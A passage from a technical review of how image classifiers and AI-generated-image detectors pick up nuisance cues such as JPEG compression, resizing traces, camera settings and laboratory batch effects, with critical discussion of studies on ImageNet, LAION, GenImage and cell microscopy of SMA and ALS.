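where n is the number of images and k is the number of classes or the number of settings, whichever is smaller. V is 0 if the class gives no information about the setting, and 1 if it determines the setting completely.

V was 0.047 for ImageNet-1k and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k. Both values are small, and part of each comes from chance, because random unevenness in the table pushes V above zero. Unrelated labels would give an uncorrected V of about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and about 0.04 for ImageNet-21k, which has some 14 million images in nearly 22,000 classes.

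The encoders trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to compression and cameras than those trained on ImageNet-1k, as Stojnić and colleagues had predicted. But the two datasets also differ in size and number of classes, and the training methods were not quite the same, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Their main experiment used 22 compression settings, which combined 11 quality levels between 75 and 95 with two modes of chroma subsampling. They randomly assigned one setting to each of the 1,000 classes, then recompressed every training image. With probability p an image got the setting of its class, and otherwise it got one of the 22 at random, so Cramér's V between class and setting was roughly equal to p. They trained a new ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet34, on each version of the data.

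As p rose, the compression setting became easier to predict from the embeddings and interfered more with object recognition. About 45 classes share each setting, so even at p = 100% the setting could only narrow down the possible classes, but the network still relied on it.

On the original ImageNet test images, weak links between compression and class did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but accuracy fell as the link grew strong. When Stojnić and colleagues compressed the test images by the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose with p. A random split would provide only the second kind of test set, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that the networks were getting better at recognising objects.

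At p = 0, where the setting was assigned purely at random, a linear classifier barely beat guessing at predicting the setting from the embeddings. The pixels still contained traces of 22 settings, as they did at every other value of p, but randomised processing had made those traces useless for identifying the object, and the network largely stopped encoding them.

The fair comparison is between p = 0 and higher values of p, because all of those versions were recompressed in the same way. With a network trained on the original ImageNet, the classifier identified the correct setting out of six 37.3% of the time, against 16.7% by chance, but the original images also had a different mix of compression settings. Recompression doesn't completely undo earlier compression, so p = 0 may not remove every link between compression and class that was in the original files.

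Tests of individual layers detected the compression setting in all the networks after the first two of five blocks of layers. In the network trained on the original images, the setting became harder to detect in the deeper blocks, while in a network trained with a strong link it became easier.

The deeper blocks of that second network also kept traces of resizing, although only compression had been tied to the class. Raising p also made camera manufacturer and aperture easier to detect. The networks seem to become sensitive to faint pixel patterns of many kinds. Stojnić and colleagues got similar results when they tied resizing to the class, and when they replaced ResNet50 with transformers, a different type of network.

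### Camera settings in captioned photographs

LAION is a collection of captioned web images that many developers use to train vision-language encoders. Stojnić and colleagues used a version in which about 40 million images still include a record of the camera settings. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics automatically and found that some topics have typical settings. For example, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. This link arises because people photograph football from the edge of the pitch, not because of a mistake in collecting the images.

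The researchers could not change the camera settings of existing photographs, so they varied the link between topic and settings by choosing which photographs to keep. They made three training sets of 6.4 million images each. The first was a random sample, with a Cramér's V of 0.255 between topic and camera settings. For the second, they kept only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166.

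Encoders trained on the set with the strongest link were the most easily misled by camera type and the worst at recognising objects. Those trained on the set with the weakest link were the best at recognising objects and tended to be the least misled by camera type. It was less clear whether the link made camera settings easier to read from the embeddings.

This evidence is weaker than that from the compression experiment, because selecting images by topic and setting also changes their content. For example, the strengthened set may have less variety within each topic. The results still agree with those of the compression experiment, and they concern a link that occurs naturally.

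### Training the sensitivity away

A developer who can't rebuild the dataset can try to make the traces harder to use, for example by augmentation, which means randomly altering training images each time the network processes them. For ResNet50, Stojnić and colleagues added colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion to the usual alterations. Ramos and colleagues had already found that similar alterations make a vision-language encoder less sensitive to the traces. This may explain why self-supervised encoders, whose training relies on heavy augmentation, do comparatively well.

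The other method applies adversarial training to the embeddings from a finished encoder. It adds one linear layer that transforms the embeddings, and a classifier that predicts the compression setting from the result. Training alternates ten times between the classifier and the layer. The layer is trained to make the classifier less accurate while keeping the embeddings close to their original values.

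The table gives results for a ResNet50 trained on the original ImageNet. The last two columns show the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between a condition where the trace helps and one where it misleads.

| Method | JPEG setting read correctly | Manufacturer read correctly | Object accuracy | JPEG gap | Camera gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
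| Augmentation | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Both methods reduce interference much more than they reduce the traces. With both applied, the linear classifier still scores above its chance levels of 16.7% and 11.1%, and a more flexible classifier might recover more. The adversarial layer was trained only against compression but also reduced the camera gap, which is consistent with the network responding to faint patterns in general.

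Using the two together lowered object accuracy by 1.7 points. For several widely used encoders, the adversarial layer left accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly. It also often improved their accuracy on unusual images such as sketches, but it sometimes made DINOv2 worse, which was not very sensitive to begin with. Augmentation raised ResNet50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, though training on greyscale pictures probably helps with sketches regardless of its effect on sensitivity to compression traces.

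### Real photographs as JPEG, generated images as PNG

A good AI-generated fake may differ from a photograph in little more than faint pixel patterns, so a detector of such images can't ignore these patterns as an object-recognition program can. File compression also leaves faint pixel patterns, so a detector that has only learned to distinguish file formats can easily be mistaken for one that detects fakes.

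In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) compared six datasets that researchers use to train and test detectors of AI-generated images. In all six, most or all of the real photographs were compressed as JPEGs, while the generated images were PNG files, a format that loses no detail. In most of the datasets, the real and generated images also differed in size. In GenImage, one of the largest, the real photographs come from ImageNet in many sizes, and most were compressed at JPEG quality 96. The generated images come from eight generators and have only four sizes, all square.

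ResNet50 detectors trained on GenImage started classifying many generated test images as real once those images were compressed, even at quality 95. This alone doesn't prove that the detectors relied on the file format, because compression can also erase traces of generation. *CO-SPY* (2025) reports that compression greatly reduces the differences in fine detail between real and generated images.

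Grommelt and colleagues tested detectors on real photographs of faces stored as PNG files, which contain no traces of generation for compression to erase. One detector correctly classified 80.45% of them as real, rising to 94.84% after compression at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. They conclude that compression itself made the pictures look real to the detector. But the detector may instead have learned that generated images have unusually rich fine detail, in which case smoothing any picture would make it look more real.

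In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) show that detectors can learn the image format as a class cue. They trained three copies of a detector on 800 real photographs and 800 matching generated images, compressing only the real photographs for the first copy, only the generated images for the second, and both classes by random amounts for the third. Compressing the test images shifted the first copy's scores towards "real" and the second's towards "generated". The third's scores hardly moved until the compression became severe. The second copy's shift towards "generated" shows that compression does more than erase traces of generation.

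Image size can also reveal whether an image is real or generated. Grommelt and colleagues found that a detector trained on 128×128 images from the generator BigGAN made most of its mistakes on very small real photographs. Detectors trained on larger generated images made more mistakes on larger photographs.

### What happens when the formats match

Grommelt and colleagues next retrained their detectors with all images at JPEG quality 96. On test images compressed at quality 95, the new detectors' accuracy averaged 67.17% across generators, compared with 53.91% for the old ones. On uncompressed test images, matching the formats improved accuracy on unfamiliar generators only marginally.

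Matching the sizes as well had a larger effect. Average accuracy rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet50 and from 74.09% to 85.83% for a transformer, even though the stricter selection left fewer than a quarter of the training images. Some scores fell, including those of detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images and tested on images from Wukong, a generator with the same output size. They lost about seven points, which suggests that size had inflated the earlier result.

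Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, tested eight published detectors on GenImage after saving the generated images as JPEG files at quality 96. The detectors' average accuracies ranged from 50.3% to 84.7%, where chance is 50%. The developers of the two best detectors had made each generated training image from a real one, so that the pair matched in content.

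This kind of matching still left a clue in the fine detail. Researchers often do it by passing a real photograph through the part of an image generator that compresses pictures and rebuilds them. The rebuilt picture looks identical but has more fine detail than the photograph, probably because JPEG compression had removed some from the photograph. One detector, SAFE, recognised 93% of the rebuilt pictures, but far fewer after Chen and colleagues removed a little of the finest detail.

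To fix this, they copied the finest detail from the photograph into the rebuilt picture and then blended the two. A detector trained on such pairs averaged 95.5% on the re-saved GenImage, compared with 86.2% for the same design trained on plain rebuilt pictures. Plenty of evidence of generation had therefore survived saving at quality 96. The older detectors failed because they had learned to rely on other cues, either the file format or traces of generation that were lost in re-saving.

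Format bias doesn't explain every result on these datasets. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examines detectors that aren't trained on labelled real and generated images, so they can't learn this shortcut. Re-saving all of GenImage at quality 95 left the detectors' rankings unchanged, but it halved one detector's small and unexpected apparent improvement under stronger compression.

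### Detection benchmarks in 2026

Many researchers now match the file properties of real and generated images before testing. *Déjà VAE* (2026) describes saving every test image as a JPEG at quality 95 and pairing generated images from one collection with real images of the same size. For *Defake-o3* (2026), the developers cropped generated images to the proportions of real photographs so that a square shape would no longer indicate a fake.

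Converting all images to one format can still leave compression clues. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a dataset whose real pictures were in WebP, another compressed format, and whose generated ones were JPEGs. Converting the generated pictures to WebP weakened the shortcut but didn't remove it, because they had now been compressed twice. Saving everything as JPEG could have created a new clue, because the generated pictures still had their original 8×8 JPEG grid, which a second JPEG compression would line up with, while the real ones had lost theirs.

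In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on JPEG images of 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces. They checked the compression only after a reviewer asked about it, using 250 images of each class. All the real images in this sample used one table of rounding values and all the generated ones used another, so a program could separate the classes from the file headers without using any pixels.

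Singh and colleagues' best detector had an AUC of 0.996 on the faces, meaning it ranked a generated face above a real one 99.6% of the time. On 80 screenshots its AUC was 0.456, where guessing gives 0.5. They point out that the detector may have relied on a compression clue that the screenshots lacked, or may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. Retesting with both classes of faces compressed the same way would help to distinguish these explanations, but they have not done this.

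The same doubt applies to larger benchmarks. For *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images from 26 recent generators and an equal number of real ones, and saved them all as JPEG files. Most of the 15 published detectors they tested scored close to 50%. AIDE, for example, scored 49.7% and detected only 0.1% of the generated images. The shared format may have lowered the scores, but so may the generators, which are much newer than the ones those detectors were trained on.

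After retraining on a small part of the new collection, AIDE reached 87.1%, and a detector that Ding and colleagues designed reached 88.5%. Their detector scored 69.8% and 68.3% on two other recent benchmarks. Unfamiliar generators could explain some of that drop, as could clues peculiar to the new collection, whose real photographs came from LAION and had probably already been JPEG-compressed.

Careful matching does not make detectors robust either. *REALIS* (2026) applied the same filtering to both classes in its dataset of 1.43 million images from 42 generators and real sources. Mild processing still sharply reduced detectors' performance, mostly because they began to classify real photographs as fake.

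Ricker and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor guide to such problems, and instead measure how far a change to an image moves the detector's score. If compression moves the scores of real and generated images by equal amounts in opposite directions, the detector has only become less certain. If the movements don't cancel, Ricker and colleagues call the detector biased. All six published detectors they tested were biased. Compression moved AIDE's scores strongly towards "real", although its accuracy went up on one pair of datasets.

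However, their measure can't always identify the cause. If a detector labels an image "real" whenever it finds no traces of generation, compression that erases those traces would also shift its predictions in one direction, towards "real", even if its training data had been perfectly matched.

Stojnić and colleagues see the sensitivity they tried to reduce as useful for detecting generated images. Their networks trained with a strong link between compression and class did better at this than the one trained on the original ImageNet, which averaged only 57.3%. But they followed a test procedure by Utkarsh Ojha and colleagues, whose dataset is one of the six in which real photographs were JPEG files and generated images were PNG files. A network that had learned to detect compression could have scored higher because of that difference alone.

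Another of their experiments suggests that matching file settings does not fully solve the problem. They trained a network only on Stable Diffusion images saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings, and it became about as sensitive to compression and resizing as a network trained on real photographs. The generator had apparently learned to imitate the processing traces in its training pictures, along with the subjects they belonged to. Saving its output in a uniform format does not remove these traces, because they are part of the generated image.

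## Web image datasets: telling them apart by resizing traces

Grommelt and colleagues raise another worry about detectors of generated images. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, while the real photographs in GenImage come from ImageNet, so a detector might have learned to tell LAION-style pictures from ImageNet-style ones. This would require large collections of web pictures to differ enough for a network to separate them, and they do. Researchers disagree about whether networks separate them by what the pictures show or by traces of resizing.

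### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, introduced the "Name That Dataset" test, in which a classifier has to identify which dataset a new picture came from. If the datasets were all fair samples of the visual world, no classifier could do better than chance, so one that does proves that the datasets differ in some way. They trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of twelve datasets, and it identified the right dataset 39% of the time, against 8% by chance.

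Some of the classifier's success was to be expected, because certain datasets favoured city streets and others single objects. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test on cars cropped out of pictures from five datasets. The classifier still scored 61%, against 20% by chance. The cars themselves differed between datasets. For example, Caltech-101 mostly had cars seen from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

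Such differences can make a classifier perform much worse on other datasets. Classifiers trained to find pictures with cars had an average precision of 53.4% on the dataset used for training and 27.5% on the others. The four suggested causes, none of which is a trace of file processing, are which pictures people select, how photographers frame them, how labellers use words, and which pictures represent "everything else".

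Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on much larger and more varied datasets. Their main experiment used YFCC (100 million Flickr images), CC (12 million captioned web images) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages). They trained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on a million pictures from each. It identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% by chance. Adding three more datasets gave twenty possible trios, and accuracy across them ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%.

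People found the task much harder. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% accuracy, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples. A network with only 7,000 parameters, compared with 27 million in the main one, scored 72.4%.

### The case for content

Liu and He think the networks learn patterns related to what the pictures show. They first tested for memorisation by drawing three random samples from YFCC and treating them as separate datasets. When the samples were small, a network could memorise which one each picture came from, but it did no better than chance on new pictures. With the real datasets, more training pictures improved accuracy on new ones. This is good evidence against memorisation, but a network that relied on resizing traces would also do well on new pictures.

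A linear classifier trained on the frozen features of a network that had learned to tell the three datasets apart named the right ImageNet class 27.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% for an untrained network's features. So the network had learned something useful about objects, though methods designed to learn general features scored 68% and above. The test can't show how much the network used those features to tell the datasets apart.

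Liu and He degraded the pictures, in both training and testing, to destroy faint traces. Accuracy was still 80.2% with strong colour changes, 78.1% with heavy blur and 75.1% with heavy noise. It was 78.4% when they reduced the pictures to 64×64 pixels and 68.4% at 32×32. Resizing traces can't easily explain the 64×64 result, because at that size a picture that started at 100 pixels across should look about as sharp as one that started at 640.

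Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, converted every picture in the same three datasets into several forms, each keeping only some of its information, and trained a new classifier on each form. Their training was shorter, so the baseline for comparison was 82.0%.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, in greyscale | 79.2% |
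| Picture compressed and rebuilt by part of an image generator | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Coarse detail only, in greyscale | 70.4% |
| Map of object types, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| Paragraph-long caption written by a model | 66.1% |
| One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| List of objects present | about 52% |
| Average colour of the picture | 48.5% |

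The captions are the best evidence here, since they contain no pixels, yet the datasets can be told apart from them with nearly twice the accuracy of guessing. Traces could affect the captions, because the captioning model, LLaVA, processes pictures with a CLIP encoder, and Ramos and colleagues found such encoders sensitive to compression and camera traces. But a person can check the differences in the captions. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and people, and DataComp has more products on white backgrounds. Some volunteers in the earlier study had noticed the same differences.

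The captions also help to explain why people did so badly. Using only content, a model trained on millions of captions scored about 20 points higher than the researchers, presumably because it had learned many small differences in how often things appear. GPT-4o, which was given just 360 example captions, scored 52.9%. The gap between people and networks is therefore weak evidence that the networks use cues people cannot see.

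Other rows in the table are less convincing because outlines and fine detail can both depend on how sharp a picture is, and a blurred picture stays blurred when a generator rebuilds it. The scores also can't be treated as shares of a total, because a classifier may be able to identify the same picture's dataset from several forms of it.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a separate image generator on each dataset, and a classifier identified which generator had made each picture with 77.6% accuracy. This makes the worry about LAION and ImageNet more plausible, since generated pictures can evidently share the features that distinguish their training data.

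### How resizing leaves a trace

Networks usually take pictures of one fixed size, often 224×224 pixels, so developers enlarge small pictures and shrink large ones. Enlarging can't restore missing detail, so the result is blurred. Enlarging also leaves a repeating pattern. *Blind Authentication Using Periodic Properties of Interpolation*, by Mahdian and Saic, describes this pattern mathematically.

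Suppose a program doubles the length of a row of pixels, and each original pixel has independent noise with variance σ². Every second new pixel falls exactly on an old one and keeps its noise. With linear interpolation, each pixel in between is the average of its two neighbours, so its noise has a variance of (½)²σ² + (½)²σ² = σ²/2. The noise therefore alternates between strong and weak along the row. More generally, the variance at position x is

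σ² × Σₖ w(x/Δ − k)²,

where Δ is the spacing of the old pixels and w is the weight that the interpolation formula gives to an old pixel at that distance. Moving along by Δ leaves the sum unchanged, so the pattern repeats at the spacing of the old pixels. Mahdian and Saic detect it by comparing neighbouring pixels and searching for regular peaks, whose position can reveal how much someone enlarged the picture.

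Liu and He resized every test image so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, then cropped out the central 224×224 pixels. They point out that the network then can't directly use the image's original size or proportions. It could still use them indirectly, through blur or interpolation patterns.

### Testing for resizing traces

Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that this indirect route accounts for most of the success. They trained three networks on 10,000 pictures from each of the same datasets, and all three scored between 84% and 87%. Liu and He's network had reached only 72.4% with the same number of pictures.

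One reason for the difference is that the new networks were already trained on ImageNet. The pictures were also prepared differently. Liu and He first shrank any picture whose shorter side exceeded 500 pixels, keeping its proportions. Saleknia and Sabokrou describe resizing straight to 224×224, which squeezes a wide picture more horizontally than vertically. Grommelt and colleagues note that this removes more detail along one axis. A picture's original size and shape may therefore have been easier to detect in the new experiments, and their results may not fully apply to the older networks.

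Saleknia and Sabokrou base their argument on plots of picture size, measured as the average of height and width. YFCC pictures cluster tightly around one size, while DataComp and LAION have broad distributions that overlap. Most of the networks' mistakes fell in the size ranges where datasets overlap, as expected if the networks used size. But DataComp and LAION also have similar content, since both come from Common Crawl and their makers used CLIP to select pictures that match their captions. Saleknia and Sabokrou don't report results for a classifier trained on height and width alone, which would have been a simple nuisance-only test.

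Their next experiment is better because it removes content. They generated abstract textures, 1,000 at 100×100 pixels and 1,000 at 640×640, and classified them with the networks trained on real pictures. DataComp is the most common source of real pictures at the smaller size, and CC is more common at the larger size. On average, the networks assigned 80% of the small textures to DataComp, but 24% of the large ones. The share assigned to CC rose from 9% to 52%.

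So size can change a network's answer, but tests on textures don't measure how often it determines the answer for a photograph, where the network can also use people, products and landscapes. Testing on textures is like testing the classifier in the 75/90 example on pictures with no S, where it has to rely on N. The cue may also simply be blur, since a 100-pixel texture enlarged to 224 pixels has little fine detail.

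The other two experiments with these networks changed the real pictures:

| Network | Ordinary pictures | Two-step resizing | Residual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.21% | 70.91% | 88.46% |
| MViTv2 | 86.53% | 68.36% | 89.37% |
| EfficientViT | 85.01% | 71.64% | 88.87% |

Saleknia and Sabokrou used two-step resizing, shrinking each picture to 112×112 pixels and then enlarging it to 224×224, so that every picture ended with the same enlargement. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 points. A 112×112 picture has only a quarter as many pixels as a 224×224 one, so the procedure also removes real detail, such as small objects, lettering and the texture of cloth. The fall could be due to the loss of this detail or the loss of the original resizing traces.

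Reducing pictures to 64×64 removes even more detail, yet it lowered the accuracy of Liu and He's network by only about six points. The new networks may have relied more on resizing traces, or they may cope less well with missing detail because they were trained on a hundredth as many pictures. Two-step resizing also leaves some traces in place, as Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge, so the remaining 68–72% accuracy can't be attributed to content alone.

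Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each picture to 224×224, enlarged it back to its original size and took the difference from the original, called the residual. Networks trained on residuals did better at telling the datasets apart than those trained on ordinary pictures. The residual consists of the detail that shrinking removes, including edges and textures of whatever is in the picture, although Saleknia and Sabokrou treat it as a record of resizing alone. Zeng and colleagues reached 73.2% accuracy using only the outlines of objects.

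Residuals also exaggerate differences in image size. A large photograph loses a lot of detail when shrunk to 224 pixels, so its residual is strong, while a 100-pixel picture loses almost none and its residual is nearly blank. The networks trained on ordinary pictures received only the 224×224 versions, which lack the detail that residuals contain. A high score on residuals is therefore poor evidence of what those networks used.

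Saleknia and Sabokrou also suggest that more training pictures help because they give the network a better estimate of each dataset's range of sizes. Their own plots count against this, since 2,000 pictures reproduce CC's size distribution almost perfectly, whereas the accuracy Liu and He measured kept rising between 10,000 and a million pictures per dataset. A network would not need the extra pictures to learn the sizes, though it might need them to learn to detect the resizing traces.

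### Grouping pictures without dataset labels

If researchers remove one trace, a classifier trained on dataset labels may rely on another. Saleknia and Sabokrou therefore propose measuring differences in content without training on those labels. They computed an embedding of each picture with DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, compressed it to 20 numbers, and used a standard algorithm to group the pictures into three clusters by similarity. They then matched the clusters to the datasets in the way that gave the highest accuracy.

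Accuracy was 46.95%, compared with 33.3% by chance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten object classes, the same procedure recovered the classes with 81.80% accuracy. Larger versions of DINOv2 did better on CIFAR-10 but no better on the web datasets. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the web datasets differ much less in content than the results of supervised classifiers suggest.

Datasets can differ consistently even when clustering accuracy is low, because clustering finds the largest differences among pictures, and these may not be the ones that separate the datasets. Suppose two collections are each half dogs and half cats, and every animal in one collection wears a collar. Two clusters would probably separate dogs from cats and score 50%, although anyone who noticed the collars could tell the collections apart perfectly. With two to ten clusters, the match to the web datasets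 stayed weak. This makes it unlikely that the datasets differ by a few large, distinctive groups of pictures, but there could still be many small differences in how often particular kinds of picture appear.

A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 embeddings scored 66.91%, so the embeddings contain much more information about the source than the clusters reflect. Some of that information may come from resizing traces. To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp pictures with a program that fills in plausible detail, then tried to separate the enlarged pictures from the originals. The linear classifier scored 76.61% and clustering scored 50.01%, where chance is 50%.

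They count this in favour of clustering, since it was unaffected by a difference unrelated to content. But clustering can completely miss a difference that a linear classifier detects three times out of four, so it could also miss an equally strong difference in content.

The clusters do reflect some of the pictures' content. Among the correctly clustered pictures, Saleknia and Sabokrou saw people and interiors from CC, products and logos from DataComp, and landscapes and streets from YFCC. CLIP then assigned 84–86% of each group to its expected theme. These percentages are weak evidence about the datasets as a whole, because they cover only correctly clustered pictures and the researchers chose the themes by looking at such pictures. The themes largely agree with what Zeng and colleagues found in captions.

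### Letting chance decide the size

Existing evidence makes it likely that networks can use both content and resizing traces, but does not show how much the traces add. An experiment could measure this by making image size independent of dataset while removing the same amount of detail.

The test would use equal numbers of photographs from each dataset, all large enough to shrink to any size on a common list, and make two versions of them. In the first, a program shrinks each photograph to a size drawn at random from those typical of its own dataset. In the second, it draws the size from all three datasets pooled. Both versions go through the usual preparation, and a new network is trained and tested on each. The photographs, the number of resizing steps and the overall mix of sizes are the same, so any drop in score on the second version would show how much the link between size and dataset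 had helped.

Grommelt and colleagues controlled size differently when working with generated images of 512×512 pixels. They kept only real photographs with both sides between 450 and 550 pixels, balanced the object classes, and cropped every training picture to 450×450 before shrinking it. This avoids an extra resizing step. Web datasets, though, have no class labels to balance, and a narrow range of sizes might select unusual pictures. The two-version experiment also skews the selection, but less, because it leaves out pictures that were small to begin with, such as many logos.

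Neither method removes traces of resizing or compression done before a picture entered its dataset, so the score on the second version would still be an upper limit on what content contributes. To find out what an existing network relies on, one could also shrink YFCC photographs to sizes typical of DataComp and check which dataset the network predicts.

If the classifier relies mainly on resizing traces, its accuracy on the second version should fall towards the 47% found by clustering, but it should stay near 80% if the traces matter little. The caption results suggest that accuracy would stay well above 47%.

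## Cell microscopy: laboratory, batch and cell density in place of disease

Web pictures already have a size and a compression history when they enter a dataset. Biologists who photograph cells make their own images, so they can randomise where each sample goes and when they process it. This removes some artefacts, but not those that were in the cells before the experiment.

### From a donor to an image

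Many studies of disease in cells start with a small piece of skin from a patient or a healthy volunteer. The cells grown from one sample are called a cell line, which a laboratory can freeze, ship and thaw. Technicians put cells from each line into wells, the small cups of a plate. A common plate has 96 wells, in eight rows of twelve. A few days later, the technicians preserve the cells, stain them with fluorescent dyes and photograph several places in each well with an automated microscope. Cell Painting, the most widely used method of this kind, uses six dyes and records them in five separate images.

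Nuisance variables can enter at every step. Clinics may take skin from the arm or the leg, and laboratories may grow cells for different lengths of time before freezing them. Position on the plate also affects measurements. *Constraint Optimization of MicroPlate Designs* (Gindullin and Francisco Rodríguez, 2026) describes gradients along rows or columns, usually caused by faulty pipetting equipment, and bowl-shaped patterns, often caused by uneven temperature or humidity. Staining and imaging add differences in dye concentration, lamp brightness and focus.

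A batch is a group of samples processed together under the same conditions, such as a dozen plates prepared in the same week. *Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling* (Arevalo, Su and colleagues, 2024) defines batch effects as variation in the data caused by unintended technical differences rather than the biology under study. They occur even within a single laboratory, because its dyes, lamps and cell growth vary over time.

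### Skin cells from patients with spinal muscular atrophy

Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is a severe inherited disease of the nervous system. The genes involved are active in every type of cell, so skin cells might show signs of it. *It's easy to fool yourself* (Venugopalan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to distinguish patients' skin cells from those of healthy people. *Applying Deep Neural Network Analysis to High-Content Image-Based Assays* (Yang, Lipnick and colleagues, 2019), by many of the same researchers, gives a fuller account.

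The researchers began with a pilot experiment on six cell lines. They scored the focus of the images with a network trained on artificially blurred images, then mapped the scores by position on the plate. Images of cells near the centre were sharper than those of cells near the edges. If most of the patients' cells had been near the edges, a classifier could have used blur to predict the disease.

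For the main experiment, the researchers used only the inner 60 wells. They also photographed each spot at five depths and combined the images by keeping the brightest value of each pixel. The focus improved greatly, but they had also changed the microscope and the type of plate, so it is unclear which change helped most.

The main experiment used 27 cell lines, 12 from patients and 15 from healthy people, all male. The researchers put every line in both of two batches, prepared weeks apart, so batch was unrelated to disease. They set aside three healthy lines for technical checks and paired the other twelve with the patients by age. In each of twelve folds, they trained a convolutional network on eleven pairs and tested it on the remaining one, using a different test pair each time. No donor's cells were in both the training and test sets of a fold, so the network could not score well by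 recognising individuals.

The network ranked wells of patient cells above wells of healthy cells with an average AUC of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. It did better than chance in eleven folds and worse in one.

### The pair from a single laboratory

All the healthy lines came from the Coriell Institute, a cell bank in New Jersey. Eleven of the patient lines came from a repository at Columbia University, and one came from Coriell. The model failed only in the fold that tested the Coriell patient.

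A classifier that recognised only the laboratory would produce almost the same pattern. In eleven folds it would rank every well from Columbia above every well from Coriell, giving an AUC of 1. In the remaining fold both lines come from Coriell, so its AUC would be about 0.5, no better than chance. Its average would be about 0.96, higher than the network's 0.83. The network's average is therefore no evidence that the network had learned anything about SMA.

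The training data also differed in the fold that failed. With the Coriell patient held out, all the patients in the training set came from Columbia and all the healthy donors from Coriell, so the network could have separated the two groups by laboratory alone. In every other fold, the training set included the Coriell patient, whom that rule would have misclassified as healthy.

Still, one fold is weak evidence of a shortcut. It compares cells from only two people, and any small difference between their cell lines recurs in all their wells, so the AUC can easily fall near 0 or 1 by chance. The patient's cells may have been unusual, and if one of the twelve folds was going to fail for an unrelated reason such as that, there was a one in twelve chance that it would be this one. Yang and colleagues also tried two simpler classifiers on embeddings of the images. These had average AUCs of 0.77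 and 0.74, and neither showed signs of depending on the laboratory.

The researchers then trained twelve more networks to test the Coriell patient against different healthy donors. The networks did not consistently classify this patient as either ill or healthy. A network that had learned a reliable sign of SMA should usually have classified the patient as ill, but the evidence is limited because all twelve tests concern the same person.

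Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the network may have relied on differences due to disease, laboratory or both. They also found that networks trained on one batch worked on the other, and suggest that the method may therefore work under other experimental conditions. This result shows that the networks didn't need batch effects, but it doesn't rule out laboratory effects, because both batches contained the same cell lines.

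More analysis of these images could not settle the matter. There are no healthy lines from Columbia, so nobody can compare healthy cells from the two laboratories. A new experiment would need several patients and several healthy donors from each laboratory.

### Predicting the batch from control wells

Every plate contained the same three healthy cell lines, which the researchers had set aside as controls, so consistent differences in their appearance between plates had to come from the processing. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on images of these cells to predict how a well had been processed. This works like a nuisance-only test, except that it holds the intended signal constant instead of removing it.

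Yang and colleagues first used a network trained on ImageNet to turn each cell's images into an embedding of 320 numbers. They took the median embedding over about 2,000 cells in each well, then trained a random forest on two thirds of the wells and tested it on the rest. To measure chance level, they repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, the check missing from Noyan's blur measurements.

| What the forest predicted | Accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
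|---|---|---|
| Batch | 99.2% | 50.7% |
| Plate | 39.5% | 8.1% |
| Column | 61.9% | 50.1% |
| Row | 26.5% | 17.6% |

The forest distinguished the batches almost perfectly, but the first batch used plastic-bottomed plates and the second used glass-bottomed ones. The test can't show whether the forest detected the type of plate or other differences between the batches. Rows and columns were harder to predict, though a stronger model might do better. Yang and colleagues chose a simple model because they only wanted to know whether the traces existed.

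Control wells can reveal artefacts that arise during the experiment, but not those already in the cells. All three control lines came from Coriell, so this test could not have detected the difference between the laboratories.

### Counting neurons instead of diagnosing them

The second study by Venugopalan and colleagues was on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. The researchers avoided differences between donors by growing neurons from two lines of stem cells with the same genetic background, one of which had a mutation in TDP-43, a gene linked to ALS. They grew five separate batches and held out each one in turn, training classifiers on the other four and testing them on the batch held out.

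A convolutional network was only slightly better at telling mutant neurons from normal ones than a classifier given just the number of cells in each image, or one given 63 simple measurements, such as the area and brightness of the stained regions. There was no separate test set, so even this small lead may be partly due to choices made while developing the network. Heatmaps also suggested that the network used empty areas to identify normal neurons. Heatmaps alone can be misleading, but here they agree with the result from cell counts.

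Holding out a batch did not expose this cue, because the difference in density recurred from batch to batch.

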